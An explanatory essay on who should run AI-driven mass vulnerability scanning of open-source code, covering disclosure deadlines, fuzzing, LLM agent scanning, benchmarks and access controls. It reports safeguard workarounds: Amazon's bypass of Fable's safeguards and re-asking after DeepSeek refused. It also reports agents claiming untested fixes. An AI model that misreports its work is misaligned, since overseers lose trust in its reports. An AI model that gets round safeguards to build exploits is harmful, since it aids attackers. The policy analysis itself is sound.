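# Who should be allowed to run mass AI vulnerability scanning of shared software

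## What shared software is and how its flaws are reported

Mass AI vulnerability scanning is the use of AI models to search the code of many software projects at once for security flaws. Its natural target is open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change under the terms of its licence. AI companies, governments and industry groups now run or coordinate such scans. The customs for handling the flaws they find are much older. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) traces them back about 25 years and describes a process built around human working hours and abilities.

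### Software that other software depends on

An open-source project is usually hosted on a public site such as GitHub. A small group of maintainers, often volunteers, accept changes to the code and release new versions. Other programmers build on it. A company writing a shopping site, for example, might use one library (ready-made code that other programs call on) to encrypt its traffic and another to keep its logs, and those libraries use further libraries. Each of these is a dependency of the site. The original project is upstream, and everyone who builds on its code or ships it is downstream. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), it would be difficult and perhaps impossible to name a program or website in daily use that does not rely on open-source code.

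A mistake in a popular library is therefore a mistake in every program that includes it, and the owners of those programs may not know it is there. Heartbleed, made public in April 2014, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by a large share of the world's web servers. Anyone on the internet could ask an affected server for more data than it should return and receive pieces of its memory, sometimes including passwords or private encryption keys. Log4Shell, made public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to write log entries. If an attacker got a program to log a specially written line of text, the library could fetch code from the attacker's machine and run it. Log4j was often several layers down inside other products, so many organisations first had to find out whether they used it.

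### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Most bugs are useless to attackers. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading private data, altering data without permission, or stopping the component from working.

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends partly on what the software is for. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and many other projects, says that if a program already requires full control of the machine, its ability to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, usually don't count a crash that a malicious server can cause, because the server could do similar damage by stalling. A project may set out these judgments in a threat model,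 a statement of which attacks it does and does not try to defend against. An outsider who scans the code without reading that statement will report flaws that the maintainers have already ruled out.

An exploit is a method, usually code, for using a vulnerability to cause harm. A proof of concept is code that demonstrates that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Maintainers want one because it shows that the code is vulnerable now, not just that it might be in theory. A serious attack often requires chaining several flaws together, so a proof of concept for one of them can be far from enough to carry out the attack. A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to the people who could fix it.

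CVE records and GitHub Security Advisories are both used to track flaws in shared software. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a record and a unique identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations called numbering authorities, including GitHub and the curl project, assign the identifiers, each within its own scope. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* describes how maintainers open a private draft advisory, discuss the flaw there, write the fix in a temporary private copy of the code and then publish the advisory. GitHub reviews it and may send automatic alerts to projects that depend on the affected code, which can take up to 72 hours. If the maintainers publish before they have a fixed version, the alert still goes out, but users have no safe version to move to.

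### An ordinary disclosure, step by step

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the maintainer and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The curl project's written procedure is a good model because it specifies who can see a report at each stage.

When a researcher finds a serious flaw in curl, only that researcher knows about it at first, unless somebody else has found it independently, which security people call rediscovery. The researcher reports the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for receiving such reports, where it reaches a handful of trusted people on curl's security team. Many smaller projects have no private channel like this. For those, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* recommends posting a public message that asks for a security contact and gives no details about the bug.

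Next, the team triages the report by checking whether the finding is real, new and serious. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* suggests acknowledging a report within a day or two, then sorting it as intended behaviour, an ordinary bug, a feature request or a vulnerability. Only vulnerabilities need to stay secret. The curl team now keeps only high and critical ones private, and asks reporters to move flaws of low or medium severity to the public issue tracker, where anyone can help fix them.

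The two sides then agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep the flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Reporters typically state how long they will wait, and maintainers who need more time explain why at this point. According to OpenSSF, each extra day gives attackers another chance to find the flaw while users are unaware of it, but ending the embargo reveals the flaw to any attackers who had missed it.

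During the embargo, only the reporter and curl's security team can see the private branch where they write the patch. This secrecy means that fewer people review the change, and the private copies that GitHub provides have lacked access to projects' automated test systems. The team may have to bring in others if it lacks the right expertise. CNCF's *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026), written for small and medium projects, recommends admitting only people whose direct help is needed for the fix.

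Maintainers of widely distributed software then have a larger group to tell. Most Linux users get curl from a distributor such as Debian, Red Hat or Ubuntu, which packages thousands of projects into one operating system. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* describes two private mailing lists through which distributors learn of flaws before the public does. The narrower list has twenty Linux distributors, including Amazon and Microsoft, and the wider one adds four other systems, including FreeBSD. Members may use what they learn only to protect their own distribution's users, and must report any leak. Openwall accepts embargoes of up to 14 days and prefers fewer than seven; curl notifies the list no more than seven days before a release. So for about a week, some two dozen organisations know about the flaw, as well as a handful of maintainers.

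Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in products made by Google and others, however, does not share its reports with affected third parties by default. Project Zero (2019, since updated) says that sharing under embargo had led to a greater risk of leaks, slower patch releases and inconsistent rules about whom to include. OpenSSF considers advance notice probably unnecessary unless many vendors build on the project.

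Up to 48 hours before the release, the curl team moves the fix into the public code. Anyone who reads the change can now work out the flaw. The team then publishes the release with an advisory that credits the reporter and includes the CVE number, and sends announcements to curl's mailing lists.

Users are still vulnerable until they install the update. Security people call this delay the patch gap. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, drew attention to an earlier delay inside it, between the upstream fix and its inclusion in downstream vendors' products. A phone owner, for example, cannot install a fix until the phone's maker has adopted it. By November 2026, Project Zero's working assumption was that an attacker could have an exploit almost as soon as the patch appeared.

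### Where the 90-day deadline came from

Researchers argued for years about whether to publish flaws before a fix existed. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to tell everyone at once, so that users could protect themselves and vendors would feel pressure to fix the flaw. Supporters of what was then called responsible disclosure told only the vendor and let it take its time. Fixed deadlines were a compromise. CERT/CC (2000), a coordination centre for vulnerability reports, announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every flaw 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline and allows exceptions.

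Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) criticised vendors for invoking responsible disclosure to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. It proposed an upper limit of 60 days for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Google's Project Zero, which started in 2014, set a 90-day limit. By then, Google's researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the date, and many fixes had taken more than six months. When Google (2015) extended the 90-day limit to the whole company, it called this a "middle-of-the-road" choice and cited CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 of ZDI, another disclosure programme. The limit was thus a judgment about how fast the software industry of 2015 could reasonably patch, and was not derived from a measurement of how long a flaw stays secret.

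Project Zero's 90-day deadline seems to have pushed vendors to fix flaws faster. Of the first 154 Project Zero bugs they fixed, vendors fixed 85% within 90 days, and Willis (2020) put the share of issues fixed under deadline at 97.7% by 2019. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them, about 4.5%, without a patch. However, Project Zero itself believes some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

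The conventional disclosure period is now shrinking. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, with almost no exceptions, and would drop the extra 30 days it had allowed since 2021 for users to install a fix. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Her main reason is that AI has made it more likely that several parties, some of them hostile, will find the same flaw. Project Zero is shortening the period gradually because vendors said a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and push teams to fix whatever had a deadline before worse problems, or to give up on the deadline.

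Cheaper exploits strengthen the case for fixing flaws quickly, but they also make it more dangerous to publish unfixed flaws, a problem that a disclosure schedule does not remove. Project Zero used to defend publishing the occasional unfixed flaw by arguing that turning a report into a practical attack took so much skill and work that an attacker able to do it hardly needed the report. That argument was persuasive in 2019. In June 2026, however, the Atlantic Council relayed Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model had built working exploits from recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

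### Who searches, who knows, who decides, who repairs

When one researcher finds one flaw, the usual process leaves little to dispute. The researcher can examine the code because it is open, reports the flaw to the contact named in the project's policy, and waits while the maintainers decide how urgent it is and write a fix. After a mass scan, a single organisation may know of unfixed flaws in hundreds of projects at once, and reports to maintainers have already risen sharply in 2026. This raises four questions.

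- Who may search? Anyone with a capable model can scan public code, although some companies and governments have tried to restrict the models that do it best, and maintainers may want a say as well.
- Who may know about a flaw before a fix exists? A list of thousands of unfixed flaws is worth far more to a thief or a spy than one report on HackerOne.
- Who sets the order of repair? Maintainers rank the reports in their own queue, but nobody ranks flaws across all the projects that a scan covers.
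- Who does the repair? Finding a flaw may now take a model a few minutes, and the patch, the testing and the release still fall largely to the maintainers.

An organization that is good at finding flaws may not be fit to keep the results or decide what gets fixed first, so the four questions need not have the same answer. There are three main candidates for running the scans. AI companies build the strongest models and can afford to run them across thousands of projects. Governments can pay for scanning as a public service and already protect critical systems, though some of their agencies also keep flaws secret for their own use. Coordinated bodies, some of which act as clearing houses, collect findings from many scanners, remove duplicates and pass the rest on for repair.

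## How a mass scan works and who is able to run one

Automated searches for flaws across many projects predate language models. AI scanners still use much of the same tooling as fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed or random input until it fails.

### Fuzzing and Google's OSS-Fuzz

A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the program on each and checks whether it crashes. Many memory errors don't cause a crash. For example, a program can read a few bytes past the end of a buffer, the area of memory set aside for some piece of data, and keep running. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks around risky memory operations and, when a check fails, crashes the program and produces a detailed report. The input that caused the crash then serves as a proof of concept.

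Somebody also has to write a test harness, or fuzz target, to connect the fuzzer to the code. This is a short function that takes raw bytes and passes them to one part of the software, such as the code that opens image files. Google compares it to a unit test, a small automatic check of one component, except that it runs on millions of variations of the data. Google advises writing many small targets because a single target cannot cover a whole project.

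Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, since 2016. By May 2025 it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). Projects opt in, and Google's *Accepting New Projects* requires that they have a significant user base or matter to the world's IT infrastructure. To apply, someone proposes a change to OSS-Fuzz's code that adds a short file with the project's homepage, code address, main language and a contact for new bugs. The contact must be an established committer, meaning someone with a record of changes to the project. If applicants name someone other than themselves, Google checks with that person by email. Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* offer up to $5,000 for a first integration if the project has accepted the fuzz targets into its own repository.

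One flaw can produce thousands of crashes, so OSS-Fuzz groups similar ones and files them as a single issue, as HelpMeTest's *OSS-Fuzz Integration Guide* explains. The project's contact receives a private report with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. If the fault is in a library the project depends on, the project can copy in that library's maintainers, who then get everything they need to reproduce it. Under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, the report becomes public after 90 days or when a fix is released, whichever is earlier, with up to 14 days' grace if maintainers have already scheduled a release. OSS-Fuzz keeps testing the project to check whether the patch worked.

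Fuzzing has two large blind spots. A fuzzer can only test code that some harness reaches, and even there it may need a long time. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 324 days for fuzzing tools to find a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. Sanitizers also catch mostly memory errors and similar faults, whereas a login check that accepts an expired password runs as written and never crashes. Shi and colleagues list logic bugs, injection flaws (where a program mistakes an attacker's data for a command), timing bugs and web security problems among those that a crash-based test will miss.

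### How a language model scans code

A language model can read the code and reason about what the code is supposed to do. The scanner is usually an agent, which is a model that can run commands and act on the results, together with a harness. Here, "harness" means the ordinary software that gives the agent its tools, instructions and budget.

Anthropic used a fairly simple set-up to test Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026. According to Rathod (2026) and Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the model first ranked the files in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain bugs. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the higher-ranked ones, so that they would not all find the same flaw. Each worked in an isolated container holding a copy of the project, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the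 code, formed a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and ran the program to test it, adding debugging output where needed. Most hypotheses failed this testing. When one held up, the agent wrote a bug report with a proof of concept or steps to reproduce the problem. A final agent then judged whether the bug was real and important.

Wang and colleagues give a detailed example of the middle steps. Their agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had to reproduce a flaw in code that reads MNG files, an animated image format. It had a short description that gave the function's name and the trigger, a section of the file shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the source for the function, worked out the section's layout, and found a sample MNG file among the project's own tests. It installed a tool for viewing the file byte by byte and built a malformed copy. When that copy didn't crash the program,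 the agent added a single null byte, and the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer. The attempt took nine steps.

Agents can also use evidence that fuzzers can't. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on GhostScript, a widely used tool for handling PDF and PostScript files, fuzzing and manual analysis found nothing. The model then found a flaw by reading the project's history of code changes, and looked for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reports that this round of testing found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in total.

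Checking is still the slow part. A sanitizer crash is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's account, which can be wrong. In a sample of 200 runs, Shi and colleagues saw agents claim to have fixed a flaw without having tested the fix. Even a genuine crash may duplicate another. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 431 projects with no hints and sorted the resulting 56 crashes by hand into 22 distinct new vulnerabilities. Logic flaws often cause no crash, so the scanner has to rely on a second model's opinion or on a person. A member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher validated each of the 500 flaws that Opus 4.6 found.

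### How good the scanners are, and what they cost

The usual measure of progress is CyberGym, a benchmark Wang and colleagues built from 1,507 old OSS-Fuzz flaws in 188 projects. The agent gets the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about two dozen words long. It succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full set, 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a subset of 300. According to hugobowne's *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 51% and Mythos Preview 83%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%.

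These scores are for reproducing a known flaw from a description, which is easier than finding one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. CyberGym-E2E, the follow-up by Shi and colleagues, is closer to a real scan. It gives the agent a codebase (median length about 613,000 lines) and no hint. The agent has at most $10 and 90 minutes to find a flaw, prove it with a crash and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's own tests. GPT-5.4 did all of this on 65.9% of 920 tasks. Opus 4.6 did so on 37.9%, and on 62.6% without the cost limit.

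In most of its successes, GPT-5.4 had not fixed the flaw that the benchmark was built around. Its patch also stopped the original crash in only 22.2% of tasks. Sometimes one underlying mistake causes several different crashes, but often the code contained other flaws. Two competent scans of the same project may therefore find different flaws.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built systems to find and patch software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. In August 2025, DARPA announced that the finalists' systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They had also found 18 real flaws unknown to the organisers. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* notes that DARPA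 later corrected its preliminary patch figures, but not the number of flaws found. The Open Source Security Foundation expects to offer the competition's tools to maintainers so they can scan their own projects, its technology chief told Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

Prices have since dropped sharply. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests agents on finding flaws without a description and on patching flaws they are shown, listed average costs in November 2026 from five cents to about nine dollars per test. The $10 limit in CyberGym-E2E implies that GPT-5.4 cost no more than about $15 for each flaw it found, proved and patched. Both figures understate the cost of a live scan, where many runs find nothing and people have to be paid to sort through the rest. In the benchmarks, every task contains at least one flaw and a program checks the results. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council was still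 asking AI companies to publish what discovery costs them, along with the types of flaw they find and how maintainers respond.

At these prices, almost anyone can afford to scan. Skill is becoming less of a barrier too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in 2025, neither novices nor technically trained people could solve hard hacking exercises, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work. Users with no security background can now solve all of them with AI agents.

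### Restricting the strongest models

Anyone may read open-source code, so a rule about who may scan it has to restrict something else, most obviously access to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software first. Anthropic argued that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws had all dropped dramatically. When it announced the model, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities found with it were still unpatched. Verdent quoted Newton Cheng, who leads cyber work on Anthropic's red team, as saying that the company had no plans for a general release but expected such abilities to spread before long.

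A similar model was on general sale within weeks. By 30 April, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at security work. Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. A company that withholds a model delays access only until a competitor releases a similar one.

OpenAI instead gives different users different levels of access. The public versions of its models refuse some security requests, while people and organisations it has vetted get fuller use through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It has since added a partner programme and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. In August 2026 it said it would expand that programme and made Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product, according to Anthropic's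 *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

On CyberBench, which counts a refusal as a failure, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary form and 74.6% in a run marked "CVP", apparently for the verification programme. Without vetting, both attackers and volunteer maintainers who have never applied to the programme are limited to the less capable ordinary version.

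### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government took a blunter approach two months after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic had just publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class technology with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that AI developers might now need ways to establish their users'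 nationality.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials accused Anthropic of recklessness, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full abilities of the more advanced model. But Anthropic described a narrow technique that essentially meant asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic later acknowledged, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

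A maintainer would also ask a model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. If Anthropic's description is right, a safeguard strict enough to block the technique would also block a good deal of defensive scanning. The exploit code is a better reason for concern, since a crash is usually enough for someone who only wants to repair a bug.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but kept the restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). It dropped the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious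 activity. Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic doesn't meet these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and Fable now passes the requests that the classifier blocks to an Opus model.

The order took effect within hours because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It cut off foreign maintainers and defenders along with any foreign attackers, and for two weeks it cut off American ones too. Anthropic said it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

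### What anyone can download

No similar order can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its maker can't monitor its use or ban a user, and a user can often train away its refusals. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against company networks. They performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

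CAISI (2026), the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, also rated GLM-5.2's security abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic had used to find the 500 flaws in open-source code. Four months later, anyone could download a model of roughly equal ability.

The newest Chinese models have come even closer to the strongest models at finding and patching flaws, but they lag well behind at building exploits. The table compares Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with the strongest models on three tests. Results for the last two tests come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

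| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| CyberBench: finding and patching flaws in open-source code | 75.2%, at $2.13 per test | 80.4%, at $3.66 per test |
| ExploitBench: exploits that run an attacker's code, from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

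The comparison in the first row is a little unfair to closed models, because some of them lose points by refusing. For the other two rows, the government testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten tries, though the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

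Some researchers go further and argue that good harnesses have already made strong models unnecessary. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how its author's open-source framework reproduced some of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries, and found new zero-days, with ordinary commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. AISLE, a security company that sells such scanning, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight small or cheap models it tested detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos.

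AISLE's test was much easier than the one Mythos faced. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models received the relevant piece of code, a description of what to look for and hints about the type of bug. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that the models also raised 12 false alarms in 18 tries. In a project with 1,000 files, five of them seriously flawed, a scanner with that false alarm rate would flag all five, along with more than 660 files that were fine.

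AISLE answered the first objection by releasing a tool that scans whole codebases without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, as well as new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the tool on about 50 files with two open-weight models small enough to run locally. Both models appeared to miss the flaw at first, but a second run put that result in doubt. On this evidence, a good harness can partly make up for a weak model. It also leaves more false alarms to sort, and someone who scans carelessly can pass that job to the maintainers.

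### Whether restrictions bind only the law-abiding

Critics of access controls can use these results to argue that a ban would bind only people who obey it. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can download Kimi K3 and run it privately on public code, while a university lab or a volunteer who follows the rules would have to wait for approval. Criminals could also misuse hosted models, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across the board.

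For simply finding flaws, I think the criticism is largely correct.

Within a few months of a closed model's release, an open model nearly as good at that job is free to download, and anyone can use it to scan the code without a licence or login. The criticism is weaker for exploits. The ExploitBench results were 0 for open models and 20 for closed ones, so in mid-2026 an attacker limited to open models lacked an ability that closed-model companies could still withhold. Those companies can also watch for abuse on their own servers, and Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for this purpose.

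Supporters of restrictions reply that even a temporary delay is useful. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best systems can act before the same abilities spread without safeguards. The lag of four to seven months is between one and two and a half times the traditional 90-day disclosure period, which is long enough to find, report and fix a flaw if the maintainers can keep up. By June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported.

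The length of the delay is also hard to predict. UK AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. Only those approved by a company or government get the head start. A maintainer outside the programme benefits only when an approved scanner reports a flaw, and may have no comparable tool until an open-weight model is available to both attackers and defenders.

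## Whether a project must agree before it is scanned

Nobody has to ask a project before scanning its public code, so a maintainer who can't get access to the strongest models may still receive reports of flaws found with them. Whether scanners should have to ask depends on what they plan to do. They might read the code, probe a running service that uses it, send reports to the maintainers, or publish the flaws once a deadline passes. A maintainer could reasonably accept some of these and object to others.

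### Reading public code

An open-source licence gives everyone advance permission to read the code. The Open Source Definition, the usual test of whether a licence counts as open source, excludes licences that discriminate against particular people or fields of use, so a licence that shut out AI companies or allowed every use except security scanning would not qualify. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* likewise applies to any open-source software, but to closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to test it.

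The licence may not cover everything in a repository. *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (2025) notes that publishing code under a licence differs from publicly releasing a repository, whose other data often carry no explicit licence for study. Scanners do use those data. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, found its GhostScript flaw by reading the project's change history, which records who wrote each line. *Motivation, Design, and Ubiquity* (2007) raised the worry that a researcher who publishes code as an example of bad work could harm the person who wrote it, since anyone can look up the author. A scanner can avoid this fairly easily by leaving authors out of its reports and advisories.

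Open-source licences do not cover vulnerability reports or disclosure deadlines. They typically disclaim any warranty, so maintainers do not owe users fixes, and the licences do not require someone who finds a flaw in the code to keep it secret. Researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, but a project has no legal power to make them wait longer.

### Probing a running service

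A person can download a webmail program and attack a copy on their own machine without touching anyone else's computer. Trying the same attack on a company's live mail server means entering a machine that belongs to the company and holds its customers' mail. The program's maintainers can't authorise that, because the server isn't theirs.

The main US law here is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access certain computers without authorisation. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, updated in May 2022, federal prosecutors should bring charges only if the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough, but if the owner sends a clear written demand to stop, the department treats any later access as unauthorised.

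Prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results primarily to make the class of devices or services the computer belongs to safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, and the Department of Justice warned when it announced the policy that claiming to do research was "not a free pass".

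A company that probed thousands of live services and kept the results for its own use would have trouble meeting the last condition. Even careful researchers get limited protection, because the policy is guidance for prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court. It also has no effect on civil claims under the act, as Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out, so the owner of a probed server may still sue.

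The British government has included reform of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in the National Security Bill. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that the act's broad ban on unauthorised access was never designed for automated scanning and research at machine speed. Researchers had hoped for a legal defence for good-faith work, but Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower".

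None of this restricts mass scans that organizations such as Anthropic or a university run on their own copies of public code. The law becomes a serious constraint when the organization wants to test whether a flaw works against a real installation.

### Bug bounties as standing invitations

Owners can give strangers advance permission to test their systems by running a public bug-bounty programme. Anyone who follows the programme's terms may test the systems it lists, known as its scope, and the owner pays for flaws that qualify. A researcher who tests something outside the scope, such as a service that a supplier runs for the company, no longer has the owner's permission.

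Anthropic runs a bug bounty for its own systems through HackerOne. Researchers must register accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to their test traffic, which makes it easier to tell a tester from an intruder. A report without enough detail to reproduce the problem earns nothing. Many programmes add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. HackerOne listed an older Anthropic disclosure programme, since folded into the bounty, as having its standard safe harbour. The promise binds only the owner who makes it, not prosecutors, though they would struggle to call access unauthorised when the owner had invited it.

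Anyone is already allowed to test an open-source project's code, so its bounty only invites and pays for reports. The project can stop paying and still accept reports, as curl did in January 2026.

### Anthropic's OSS Scanner

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic began asking projects for consent, but only to send them reports that no person has checked. Until then it had scanned important projects uninvited, had people review the results and sent maintainers the flaws that reviewers confirmed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that this was no longer enough because its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and people had been able to review only about 6,000. The rest stayed with Anthropic, which couldn't fix them.

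Projects that join Anthropic's OSS Scanner skip the queue. *OSS Scanner* borrows its entry criteria from Google's OSS-Fuzz and gives extra weight to projects that handle untrusted input or have many dependents. Anthropic also looks at a project's age, how often it changes, its licence and its usage. It usually turns away new projects, as well as copies of existing ones that have not become distinct projects.

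A core maintainer applies by proposing a change to the scanner's public repository that adds a short file with the address of the code, a contact email and a recipe for building the project in a container that needs no internet access. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Launches Free AI Vulnerability Scanner for Open-Source Projects* (2026), maintainers can also add an encryption key for the emails and a threat model that says which code to test and how to classify the findings. The Hacker News counted 116 applications the day after the launch.

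According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic then runs a first scan and emails a bundle of reports that explain each suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when available, how to fix it. Later scans look for newly introduced flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. How often they run depends on demand and on how widely people use the project.

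Anthropic sets no deadline for these reports because some will be wrong. If someone at the company later confirms a flaw, Anthropic may publish it 90 days after telling the maintainers it has been confirmed. It may also set deadlines for some high-severity reports once it has more confidence in the scanner.

Early evidence suggests that the reports are good. Penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking systems with permission, checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had produced in 48 projects. They accepted 85 under Anthropic's disclosure criteria, found 11 to be real but duplicates, and rejected one. About one report in eight would therefore have taken maintainers' time without telling them anything new. All 97 were rated high or critical, so the test doesn't show how the scanner does on lesser flaws. Anthropic warns that reports can overstate severity or get a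 project's security assumptions wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A working exploit helped most, because an engineer could check the flaw right away.

OpenSSL has paid engineers to do that checking. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026), a critical German report, argues that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it solves one for maintainers depends on how much time they have. Anthropic more or less concedes this, since it intends the service for projects that already keep up with confirmed high- and critical-severity reports. That condition is sensible, but it excludes the projects that most need help.

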